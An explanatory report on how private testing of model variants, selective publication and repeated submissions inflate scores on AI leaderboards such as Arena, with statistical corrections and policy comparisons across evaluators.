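LMArena disputed the audit's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% excludes open-weight models such as Llama, which the May 2025 version of the audit reports separately at 29.7%. Together the two categories make up 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not explain exactly what its 40.9% measures. Elsewhere it wrote that over 40% of battles *include* an open model, which is a different quantity because each battle has two models.

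### From the 2024 policy to the current rules

The 2024 policy also allowed a lab to receive up to 20% of the votes after a private test, and LMSYS promised to release the same data to the public later. At that time the site relied on donations of money and computing credits.

A new version followed in December 2024. Singh and colleagues believe their questions the month before helped prompt it. By their account, it committed the site to showing models at a consistent rate and allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer models "and/or" cheaper and better ones were available. The researchers complained that the "and/or" made it impossible to tell whether a model had to meet one condition or both.

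In its 2025 reply to the audit, LMArena promised three changes. It would state openly that all labs may test multiple variants, mark models it had retired, and label some scores "provisional". The label would apply when a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel and stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Since July 2025, the site has also kept a public log of changes to its ranking method.

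LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025, which changed what "within our capacity" could mean. Its *New Product* extended the promise of equal treatment to models awaiting release, and offered flexible pricing to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models. But paying labs get guaranteed delivery dates, so they have a firmer claim on visitors' votes than a university group that waits for spare capacity. LMArena doesn't explain in the announcement whose test goes first when votes are short.

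The rules Arena published on 30 April 2026 still allow private tests, as the 2024 policy did. Only the lab receives the results, and it can still withdraw. The rules also set a minimum of 1,000 votes for a stable rating. Each variant gets its own label, so visitors can't tell which come from the same lab.

At least one of the two models in every battle must be public, so a lab can't test two of its private variants directly against each other. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, a low minimum that would allow up to 80% to include an unreleased model.

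The "preliminary" mark on pre-release scores covers more models than the label LMArena had promised, since it applies to any model that a lab tested anonymously and then released, even if there was only one variant. But the mark now stays until the model has "enough" new votes instead of a fixed 2,000, so outsiders can't predict when it will be removed. The rules on data are also vaguer, because they no longer specify what percentage the lab receives and don't commit LMArena to eventually giving the public the same conversations.

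### What became of the five recommendations

Singh and colleagues ended with five changes that they called urgent. Set against the 2026 rules, one has been adopted and another in part.

| Recommendation in the audit | Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 | Adopted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawal | A lab may withdraw an unreleased model, and only the lab sees its score | No |
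| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per lab | Labs may test multiple variants, with no stated number | No |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age, price and quality, with no balance between the groups | No |
| Choose pairs of models by how uncertain their results still are | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models | Partly |
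| List every model removed from the ranking | A public list records all models retired from battles | Yes |

The fourth is a matter of judgement. Giving new models extra battles does part of what the researchers wanted, because those models have the most uncertain scores, but giving leading models extra battles does not. Arena argues that its scores remain unbiased because the calculation corrects for unequal exposure. That addresses a worry about the ranking but not the complaint that some labs receive far more data.

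Even the fifth may have a gap. The audit's main concern was models that the site had stopped showing without formally retiring them. Arena's list covers retired models, and the rules don't specify how rarely a model must appear before it counts as retired.

On the first recommendation, LMArena has a reasonable argument for keeping the scores of discarded prototypes private, because the public can't test those models. It says it publishes scores only for models that people can use, so that they can check the results themselves.

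But the argument doesn't apply to the number of variants, which Arena could publish without revealing any private scores. Singh and colleagues also wanted labs to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch, and Willison asked for a footnote with that number beside any model in first place.

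## How much choosing the best of several tests raises a score

The five code-named variants in the earlier example all had a true score of 1,450, but the highest measured score was 1,463. Anyone who picks the highest of several uncertain measurements will tend to pick one that came out too high, an effect economists call the winner's curse. The size of this error on a ranking depends on how many variants the lab tests, how many votes each receives and how much the variants really differ.

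### Separating skill from luck

Suppose a lab tests N variants of a model. Their true scores vary around an average with a standard deviation of t points, which means that about two thirds of them lie within t points of that average. Voting then adds a chance error to each score, with a standard deviation of e points. (This e has nothing to do with the constant 2.718 in the Bradley-Terry formula.) The two kinds of variation are independent, so their squares add up, and the observed scores have a standard deviation of

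s = √(t² + e²).

If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest of the N observed scores is expected to exceed the variants' average by m × s points. The factor m is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Some of that lead is real. True differences contribute t² of the total variance s², so on average a fraction t²/s² of a variant's lead is real, and the other e²/s² is chance. Multiplying the winner's lead, m × s, by these two fractions gives

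real gain = m × t² / s

selection bias = m × e² / s.

On a retest, the winner would keep the first amount on average and lose the second.

Singh and colleagues put e at 347.4 divided by the square root of the number of votes, for a model facing equally strong opponents. That is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, Arena's current minimum, and about 6 at 3,000. The 95% margin is 1.96 times e, which matches the earlier rule of thumb.

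The simplest case is a lab that submits identical copies of one model. Then t is zero and the whole gain is luck.

| Identical variants tested | m | Luck in the best score, 1,000 votes each | Luck in the best score, 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
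| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Choosing the best of five variants raises a score through luck by more than half as much as choosing the best of 50. For comparison, 15 points separated first place from third in the late-2026 snapshot of Arena's text ranking.

Selection also makes the published margin of error wrong. The 95% interval contains the true score only about 78% of the time for the best of 10 identical variants, about 50% for the best of 27, and 28% for the best of 50.

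Real variants differ, however. Suppose there are 27 of them, the number the audit attributed to Meta, with t at 20 points and e at 10 (about 1,200 votes per variant). Then s is 22.4, and the best observed score exceeds the average by about 45 points, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. The next table keeps N at 27 and e at 10 and changes only t.

| True spread between variants (t) | Lead of the best score | Real gain | Selection bias |
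| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

When the variants differ more in quality, choosing the best one raises the score more, but less of the gain is due to luck, because a clearly better variant can win without a lucky test. A large jump in score after private testing is therefore poor evidence of a large selection bias.

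The calculation assumes that the lab releases whichever variant scores highest. Labs also consider cost, safety and their own benchmarks, and a lab that picks its second-best scorer for those reasons gets less of both kinds of gain. The calculation also uses the average variant as its baseline, which is low. A lab with good internal tests would probably have chosen a better-than-average variant without Arena, so private testing accounts for only part of the 36 points.

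The value of e is approximate too. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that results varied more than simple chance predicts. The variance was 1.71 times the expected amount in 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, and 1.13 times in a smaller set from 2025. The usual statistical adjustment would raise e by about 31% for the first set and 6% for the second.

### Why the two simulations disagreed

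The audit and LMArena each simulated how much choosing the best of several variants raises a score, and their estimates differed by up to a factor of ten. For the audit, Singh and colleagues drew the scores of up to 50 variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200, kept the highest, and averaged it over 100 runs. According to the main text of their May 2025 version, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but an appendix to that version gives the increase as 50 points for 20 variants in the same simulation.

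The two figures can't come from the same bell curve. A gain of 100 points from 10 draws requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 draws requires about 27. The smaller standard deviation is much more plausible for versions of a single model. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the NeurIPS version. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues relied on a different simulation and on tests they had run on the live site.

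LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, starting from real votes, and reported a gain of around 11 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the size of the audit's result depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen.

That is correct, but LMArena also chose a spread. It made its variants identical, which set t to zero, so its simulation could measure only luck. Singh and colleagues describe drawing *true* scores and adding no voting error, which sets e to zero. Under those assumptions, the simulated lab can see exactly which variant is best, so the whole gain is real.

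The two sides nearly agree when both consider identical variants. For 50 variants at 3,000 votes, the formula gives 14 points and LMArena's figure is 11. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 in their appendix, using a common approximation for m that is about a quarter too high for 50 variants and about double the correct value for two.

Ties may explain why LMArena's figure is below 14. The site counts a tie as half a win for each model, so votes vary less than they would if every vote had a winner. Bakshi and colleagues found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, e falls from 6.3 points to 5.1, and the best of 50 gains 11.5 points. But they also found extra variation in the votes, which raises e again, so 14 remains a reasonable estimate.

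The remaining dispute is partly about the word "bias", which Singh and colleagues use for the winner's whole lead over the average variant. In one example, with 50 variants, a true spread of 20 and 3,000 votes each, they give a bias of about 56 points. With the exact value of m, the lead is 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck. They also warn that this bias doesn't disappear even with unlimited votes, but what remains then is the real difference between the variants, which more votes shouldn't remove.

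Their formal proof has the same limit. It shows that the best of two or more scores will, on average, exceed a typical one whenever the scores vary at all. This is true whether the scores vary because of skill or luck, so the proof doesn't show how much of a published score to distrust.

LMArena was therefore closer to the truth about how much luck raises a score. But a rival lab cares about all 45 points, most of which LMArena's simulation left out.

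### Whether a real gain is a fair one

LMArena defends the real part of the gain by saying that a benchmark is supposed to help find the better variant. If users prefer one version of a model, they benefit when the lab finds out and releases it. In the worked case, the formula for Arena scores predicts that the chosen variant would win about 55% of votes against an average one of the other variants, excluding ties.

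The actual preference may be somewhat stronger. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of one model are more one-sided than their scores imply, as though the gap between the scores were 37% larger. That would raise a 55% preference to 57%. They suggest that voters comparing near-copies decide based on the few details that differ. The 37% figure falls to 19% if a tie counts as half a win for each side.

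Rival labs have a fairness complaint that doesn't depend on luck. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, A and B. Family A was weaker on average but came out ahead when its lab could test many variants and B's lab submitted only one. Suppose A's variants average 1,440 and B's average 1,450, with the same spread and voting error as in the worked case. The top scorer of 27 A variants will score about 1,485 and have a true score of about 1,476, while B's single entry will average 1,450.

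The ranking correctly places A's released model above B's, but it overstates the lead by 9 points. It also doesn't show which lab builds better models in general. If every lab has the same access to private tests, as LMArena maintains, B's lab can make up the difference by testing more, though this would take many more votes.

A more serious reply is that "better" here means only that visitors prefer the answers. The spread t measures differences in Arena score, and equally accurate variants can differ in length, formatting or charm. In April 2025 LMArena described the version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The gains in the audit's training experiment were also limited to the kind of question asked on the site.

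How much a buyer benefits depends on how closely the quality they want correlates with Arena score *among the variants the lab tested*. In the worked case, the winner's true Arena score is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average variant's. If the correlation between Arena score and accuracy in legal work, for example, is 0.3, the winner will be only about 0.5 standard deviations better at legal work. If the correlation is zero, it will be no better, and if voters reward a habit that makes answers less accurate, it will be worse.

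A high correlation across all models on the ranking doesn't settle this, because strong models from different generations beat weak ones at nearly everything, while the late variants of one model may differ mainly in style. A lab could check by running the variants it rejected through the same fixed tests as the one it released. LMArena's argument is sound for people who want what its voters want, but the 36 points, though real, may not matter to anyone else.

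### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection on Chatbot Arena itself, with Cohere's Aya Vision models, which interpret images. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of the smaller one, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error. It gave the scores as 1,069, plus or minus 27, and 1,054, plus or minus about 20. With those margins, the gap between the scores has a standard error of about 17 points. The observed gap was also 17 points, and two identical models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

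The result is therefore ordinary chance, as LMArena said. That doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, who presented the test as a minimum estimate of what a lab can gain from luck. A lab that published only the higher score would have ranked four places higher than one that published only the lower, with the same model. But the margins of error suggest that the copies received only about 600 and 1,200 votes. With the 3,000 votes that LMArena assumed in its simulation, a typical gap between identical copies would be about 7 points.

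In the other experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. Both had been serious candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them.

If these scores had the same margins of error as those of the smaller copies, chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. So the two variants probably did differ, at least in how much voters liked them. But in the audit, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the models obtained. If they picked the widest gap from several readings, chance could have produced it more easily than the 3% figure suggests.

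The second experiment is also the best available evidence on t. Its gap of 38 points implies a true spread of about 24 after subtracting the expected chance error, close to the 20 in the worked case. A single pair gives a very rough estimate, and the two models in this one were chosen partly because their strengths differed. Still, a spread of about 20 fits the evidence much better than the 65 behind the audit's largest figure.

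No lab has published the scores of a large set of private variants. LMArena has the scores of the 27 variants that the audit attributed to Meta, and could calculate t from them without naming the lab or any model.

### What fresh votes can fix

Luck in the first test doesn't affect visitors' later votes, so an evaluator can remove selection bias by continuing to test the winner. The result depends on what the evaluator does with the old votes.

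If it pools old and new votes, the score is roughly an average of the two, weighted by their numbers. The bias shrinks in proportion:

remaining bias = original bias × old votes / (old votes + new votes).

In the worked case, a bias of 9 points from 1,200 private votes falls to 4.5 after 1,200 new votes and to just under 1 after 10,800 new votes. If the evaluator uses only the new votes, the bias is zero from the start, but the score is less precise. After 1,000 old and 1,000 new votes, the nominal margin is about 15 points for a pooled score and about 22 for a score from the new votes alone.

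In its reply to the audit, LMArena wrote that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive. When early and new votes are pooled, how quickly the bias shrinks depends on the model's popularity. Suppose a model was the best of 50 identical variants at 1,000 votes each, and its score was therefore 25 points too high by chance. The bias would fall to 6 points at 4,000 total votes, about as many as the leader had in the late-2026 snapshot, and to about 1 point at 20,000. The bias is largest on launch day, when journalists write about the score.

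Arena's rules suggest that it pools votes from a model's anonymous test with votes cast after release. The rules let Arena list a newly released model using the anonymous-test votes, with the score marked "preliminary", and do not mention dropping those votes later. When Arena introduced the mark in September 2025, it wrote in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that such scores "may shift", which would be true whether it kept the earlier votes or dropped them.

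A later entry shows that Arena can also drop a model's older votes. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's claude-fable-5 on four of its rankings, using only votes cast since 1 July, although the model had been on those rankings since June. Arena gave no reason, and the main text ranking was not among the four. Arena announced the change for one model, which suggests that scores normally include older votes.

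So Arena probably pools the votes from before and after release, though it has not said so outright. If so, a score can lose its preliminary mark while still keeping part of the bias. Under LMArena's original plan of 2,000 votes before listing and 2,000 after release, half the bias would have remained, or about 9 points for the best of 50 identical variants. Arena could avoid this by basing the final score only on new votes, as it did for claude-fable-5.

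Collecting new votes can't correct for a difference in taste between voters and buyers. The part of the gain that comes from voters' actual preferences, rather than chance, remains however many new votes are collected, whether or not it reflects anything a buyer needs.

### Correcting the winner's score without new votes

Where a retest is impossible, statistics can remove some of the luck. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) presents corrections for picking the best of several options from noisy estimates. Its main example is an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts in the 1980s. Of the 13 sites, only San Jose produced a large gain, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried San Jose's programme at 12 other sites, average earnings were $1,135 lower than without it, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

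In simulations based on that trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the usual estimate overstated the winning site's effect about 85% of the time, and that the usual 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But their correction hardly changed the San Jose result, so luck alone could not explain the disappointing follow-up, and the sites probably did differ.

One of their methods, conditional inference, accounts for the fact that the winner's score is being looked at only because it beat the runner-up's. It estimates the variant's true score as the one that would put half of its winning scores above the observed score and half below. In the five-code-name example, the winner had 1,463 points, the runner-up had 1,455, and e was 11. The corrected score is about 1,456, which removes about half of the 13 points that came from luck.

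The correction depends heavily on the winner's lead over the runner-up. If the runner-up had scored 1,440, the same winner would keep almost all of its score, because a variant that far ahead would probably have won anyway. If the runner-up had scored 1,462, the winner's corrected score would drop to about 1,380, which is implausibly low given that all five variants scored above 1,430. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend, for most purposes, a hybrid method that limits the size of the correction.

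They also compared the methods on American neighbourhoods chosen for how well children from poorer families who grow up there do as adults. The uncorrected estimates put the average benefit of the chosen neighbourhoods at 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid method reduced this to 10.27 and the conditional method to 8.19. The average interval was 1.13 points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

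A simpler approach, called empirical Bayes, estimates t from the scores and then multiplies every variant's lead over the average by t²/s². The scores of the five code-named variants have a standard deviation of just under 10. Chance alone would produce 11, so the scores show no sign of real differences, and the method shrinks the winner's score all the way to the average of 1,450, which happens to be its true score.

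Shrinkage is less reliable when the true scores don't follow a bell curve. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, Andrews and colleagues found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city. The scores of a lab's variants could easily depart from a bell curve too, for example if 26 variants are much alike and the lab has tuned another to please voters. Shrinkage would then treat much of that variant's real lead as luck.

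Splitting the data avoids these assumptions. The evaluator picks the winner with one half and measures it with the other. Choosing with only half the data normally leads to worse choices, and in the job-training simulations it reduced the average benefit of the chosen training site by more than a quarter. A voting site can avoid most of that loss by choosing with all the private votes and measuring with the votes that arrive after release.

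All the corrections except fresh votes require the losing variants' scores, or at least the runner-up's, which Arena doesn't publish for private tests.

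## Limits on attempts and rules on withdrawing results

An evaluator can try to prevent inflated scores rather than correct them afterwards. It can limit how often a lab tests, tell the lab less after each test, or refuse to let it withdraw a result. The effect of a limit depends on the kind of test. On a voting site, visitors bring new questions to each variant, so repeated testing mostly gives the lab more chances to get a lucky score. A fixed test asks the same questions every time, so a lab can also use its scores to work out some of the hidden answers.

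### The ImageNet case of 2015

The organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition contest kept the test answers on their own server and let each team submit twice a week. On 2 June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit allowed about 48. Over five days in March, the team submitted more than 40 times.

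Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many nearly identical programs and use the test results to decide what to work on next.

Luck alone was probably not enough to put Baidu ahead of Google, which it led by 0.22 points. The test had 100,000 images, so a score like Baidu's has a chance error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good programs would gain about 0.18 points by luck if their errors were independent, and less if they made mostly the same mistakes, as near-copies do. This calculation doesn't include the effect of what the team learned from its scores along the way.

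The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for "this mistake". According to AIwire (2015), Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry, and he told reporters that the team hadn't broken any rules.

ImageNet's limit was hard to enforce against a team that opened 30 accounts, and even a team that obeyed it could make 104 submissions a year. Capping each lab's total submissions, and checking the lab's real identity, would fix both problems.

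### How scores give away hidden answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit a hidden test. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer knows none of the answers. The developer submits many lists of random guesses, each of which will score close to 50%. It then keeps only the lists that score above 50%, because they agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and answers each question by a majority vote of those lists.

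After 200 submissions, the majority vote should get about 55% of the questions right, while the best of the 200 random lists would score only about 52%. After 1,000 submissions, the majority vote reaches about 61%, although the developer still knows nothing about the subject.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack under the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. During a contest, Kaggle publicly ranks teams on one part of the hidden data, and it uses the rest to choose the winner. With 4,000 answers in the public part and 8,000 in the rest, the attack strongly inflated the public score, but the score on the rest stayed near 50%. Rounding scores is a weak defence, because in theory the attack works even if the site rounds them to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

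Although no serious lab would submit random guesses, developers do something similar, but less efficiently, whenever they keep the changes that raised a test score and drop the ones that lowered it.

The questions can leak too. Labs usually run their models on their own servers, so an evaluator has to send them the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that each request gives the lab a chance to record the test. This can happen on the first attempt, even if the evaluator never tells the lab its score.

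### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts feedback rather than the number of attempts. If a team's new submission beats its best reported score by more than a set margin, the evaluator reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old score.

If the margin is one point and a team's reported score is 70, and its next three submissions score 70.8, 69.5 and 71.4, the team sees 70, 70 and 71. It can't tell whether the first two were slightly better, slightly worse or terrible, so it has little information to use in an attack. Each reported improvement requires a gain of more than a point, so there can be only about 100 of them, however often the team submits.

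With k submissions and n questions, the error in an ordinary leaderboard's best score can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Under the Ladder, it grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes √(k/n) ten times as large and the Ladder's limit about 11% larger.

The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. The evaluator compares the new submission with the previous best question by question and reports an improvement only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. If a new version of a model changes from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 40 of 1,000 questions, it needs a net gain of more than six questions. A very different model, with changed results on 300 questions, needs a net gain of more than 17.

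Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings barely changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. This suggests that the method does little to distort rankings, though the original contest had shown little overfitting (scores that are too high because developers have adapted to the particular test questions).

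Running one Ladder per team works only if each team has a single account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's, would require about 30 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, which doesn't depend on who owns which account.

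The Ladder protects the hidden answers, but it doesn't show how many attempts a lab made or which ones scored below the lab's previous best. An evaluator that wants readers to see every attempt has to publish the scores that the Ladder withholds.

### How much harm repeated use has done

Hardt also co-wrote the largest study of whether this kind of overfitting happens in practice, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019). The study compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious flaw, such as a hidden part of the test with only 209 questions, or data split by person instead of at random. Roelofs and colleagues question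 whether limits on reusing a test do any good.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that ImageNet rankings also held up well, staying remarkably similar when researchers tested the models on newly collected images. Blum and Hardt had already suggested that people who react only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves, which would explain this result.

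This evidence applies only partly to AI labs. Kaggle restricts how often teams submit, so we can't tell from its contests what would happen without a limit. Kaggle teams also gain nothing from an inflated public score, because Kaggle picks winners using the other part of the data, but a lab launching a model may benefit from the public score itself. An effect of under one point can still change a ranking, as the gap between Baidu and Google shows.

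The ranking may also stay the same because everyone overfits to a similar degree. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's settings on the test as common practice, and suggests that researchers accept it because they assume models tuned this way can reasonably be compared with each other. That assumption is much weaker if one lab gets 27 attempts and another gets one.

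Two 2026 studies examine language models. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ran an attack on stored results from four multi-task benchmarks. They created thousands of combinations of two real models, each sending every question to one model or the other at random. After submitting these, they built a final combination by majority vote, much as in the attack on Kaggle. They then checked whether it was a "false winner", meaning that it came first on the reused questions but not on a fresh set.

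| Benchmark | False winners when the attacker sees only record overall scores | False winners when the attacker sees task-by-task scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

Even with task-by-task feedback, the attacker saw a combination's scores only if no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. With several tasks, many submissions can meet this condition, so the evaluator reveals far more than it does with overall scores. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the false winners to 8.4% with overall scores but only to 66.8% with task scores.

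The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any lab would make openly. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their result is a good reason to withhold task-by-task scores on a hidden test, but weak evidence that current rankings are wrong.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied ordinary development more directly, using AI agents that built machine learning models for eight datasets. Agents told only whether they had beaten their previous best did as well as, or better than, agents shown a full score after each attempt. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data (the examples used to compare attempts) and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on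 that data than on fresh data.

The experiment used mostly small models, not the ones that labs sell, but it still weakens the objection that labs need precise scores to make progress. An evaluator with a hidden test can lose little by reporting only clear improvements in one overall score. A cap of about ten attempts also makes deliberate attacks hardly worthwhile. On the 4,000-question test, ten submissions would gain a random guesser only about one point.

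### What evaluators allow

Few evaluators publish rules that cover the number of attempts, withdrawal of results and unreleased models. The table compares Arena with two evaluators that run fixed tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tests models on puzzles they haven't seen before, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI labs, runs the SEAL leaderboards.

| | Limit on attempts | Withdrawal by the lab | Unreleased models |
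| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Prize (verified leaderboard) | One run per result, costing at most $10,000; no stated number of variants | No withholding or delay at a sponsor's request | Result published within 30 days of the model's public release |
| SEAL | A model qualifies only the first time its lab encounters the questions, with exceptions | Not covered in the 2024 launch rules | Not covered in the 2024 launch rules |
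| Arena | No stated number | Allowed before release | Score goes only to the lab |

The ARC Prize Foundation says in *ARC Prize Verified* that its tests are "not a development tool" and that labs shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. A single run prevents anyone from picking the best of several, but it makes the score less precise. The hidden set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). With that many tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points.

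The foundation's publication rule sets no deadline for a variant that the lab discards, because the 30 days for an unreleased model start when the lab releases it. The foundation decides what to test, so it can refuse to test several variants, but the policy doesn't require it to refuse.

On paper, SEAL has the strictest limit, since each lab gets only one chance to be tested on a set of questions. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), which introduced the rule, allowed exceptions for major launches, with the model greyed out and the risk of overfitting noted. The rule makes sense if the main danger is that labs record the questions. But testing an old model uses up the lab's only chance, so Scale has to keep writing new questions.

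Scale Labs still states the first-encounter rule, but in October 2026 its ranking for restructuring code listed both Anthropic's Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, with neither marked as an exception. Scale may have changed the questions in between, and readers would need to know whether it did before relying on the rule.

SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, sets a quota for the hidden test in its multimodal version "to prevent abuse". Teams that need more can email the organisers, according to SWE-bench's *submit to leaderboard*. Teams can also run SWE-bench evaluations on their own computers, where a quota on official entries doesn't limit how often they try. Since November 2025, the organisers have instead restricted who may enter two of the rankings, accepting only academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications,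 according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*.

The US standards agency, NIST, avoids part of the problem in its face recognition tests. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST keeps the test images secret from the companies, often even after the evaluation has ended, and publishes detailed results. Most evaluators of language models can't keep their questions this secure, because leading AI labs are unlikely to hand over their models' weights.

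Evaluators also need to be able to remove results themselves. Organisers found several cases of cheating on Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents use a computer's command line. They now require a record of every passing trial and remove dishonest entries immediately, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*. The ARC Prize Foundation says it may publicly note when it invalidates a result. Without such a note, readers can't distinguish a score removed for cheating from one that a lab withdrew because it was low.

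### Should labs be allowed to withdraw a score?

Singh and colleagues want Arena to ban labs from withdrawing scores, because they see no reasonable scientific justification for letting labs choose which ones to publish. If every score were public, readers could count the variants a lab had tried and correct the best variant's score for luck.

Arena's objection that nobody can check the scores of unavailable models has some merit, because those scores can lead people to expect too much of the released versions. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% or 88% on the first ARC test, depending on how much computing power it used. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the versions OpenAI later released scored lower, with o3-medium at 53%.

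But the o3 preview's scores became public because they were impressive. If nobody should rely on an unreleased model's score, that applies to high scores as much as low ones. A discarded variant's score is also useful even if nobody uses the model, because it helps readers interpret the released variant's score. Labeling such scores clearly and listing them separately from the main ranking would address most of Arena's concern.

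Labs might respond to a ban on withdrawal by ending their private tests, in which case they would probably move the tests to their own staff or to paid panels of users. The ranking would survive, because most of the labs in the 2025 audit had models on it without any known private tests.

That would make Arena's scores more accurate, because they would rest entirely on fresh votes. Arena would lose income and its visitors would have less influence over new models, but neither loss is a reason to trust the current scores.

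Discouraging labs from inviting outside evaluators could do more harm in safety testing, because a lab may then release a dangerous model that nobody else has examined. A ban on withdrawing results that suits a public ranking shouldn't automatically apply to safety tests.

### What buyers can learn from silence

In theory, a lab would publish its results even without a rule requiring it to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a seller known to have information about a product's quality will reveal it if buyers are sceptical enough.

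Suppose a lab has tested a model on a scale from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the lab can withhold its score but can't lie about it. If buyers assumed that a silent lab had scored 50, the average, every lab above 50 would publish. The silent labs would then average 25, so labs above 25 would publish too. The argument repeats until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

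Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this no longer holds if the seller may have no information to reveal. A silent lab might be hiding a bad score, or it might never have run the test. In the same example, if buyers think there is a 75% chance that the lab has run the test, labs with scores below 33 stay silent, and buyers treat silence as a score of 33. The figure drops to 24 if buyers are 90% sure, and to zero if they are certain.

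Arena's readers are in the position that Dye described. They don't know whether a lab tested one variant or 27, so a lab can publish a single score without revealing that it has others. If the number tested were public, readers who saw that 26 scores were missing could reasonably assume that most were lower, and a lab whose variants all did well would have a reason to publish them.

Some labs would keep quiet even with a public count, because real buyers are less attentive than those in the theory and labs have other reasons for silence, such as keeping their plans from rivals. The count would still help, because readers can use it without the lab's cooperation.

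### Publishing a count, the scores or a delayed record

An evaluator could at least print the number of attempts beside each score. If a new model is marked "best of 27" and each variant received about 1,000 votes, readers know that luck may have added up to about 22 points. The evaluator has to count every test that received even one vote, including those the lab stopped early, or labs will withdraw weak variants to keep them out of the count. It also has to include all the tests a lab ran in a fixed period before the release, because the lab could otherwise claim that the failures belonged to a different project.

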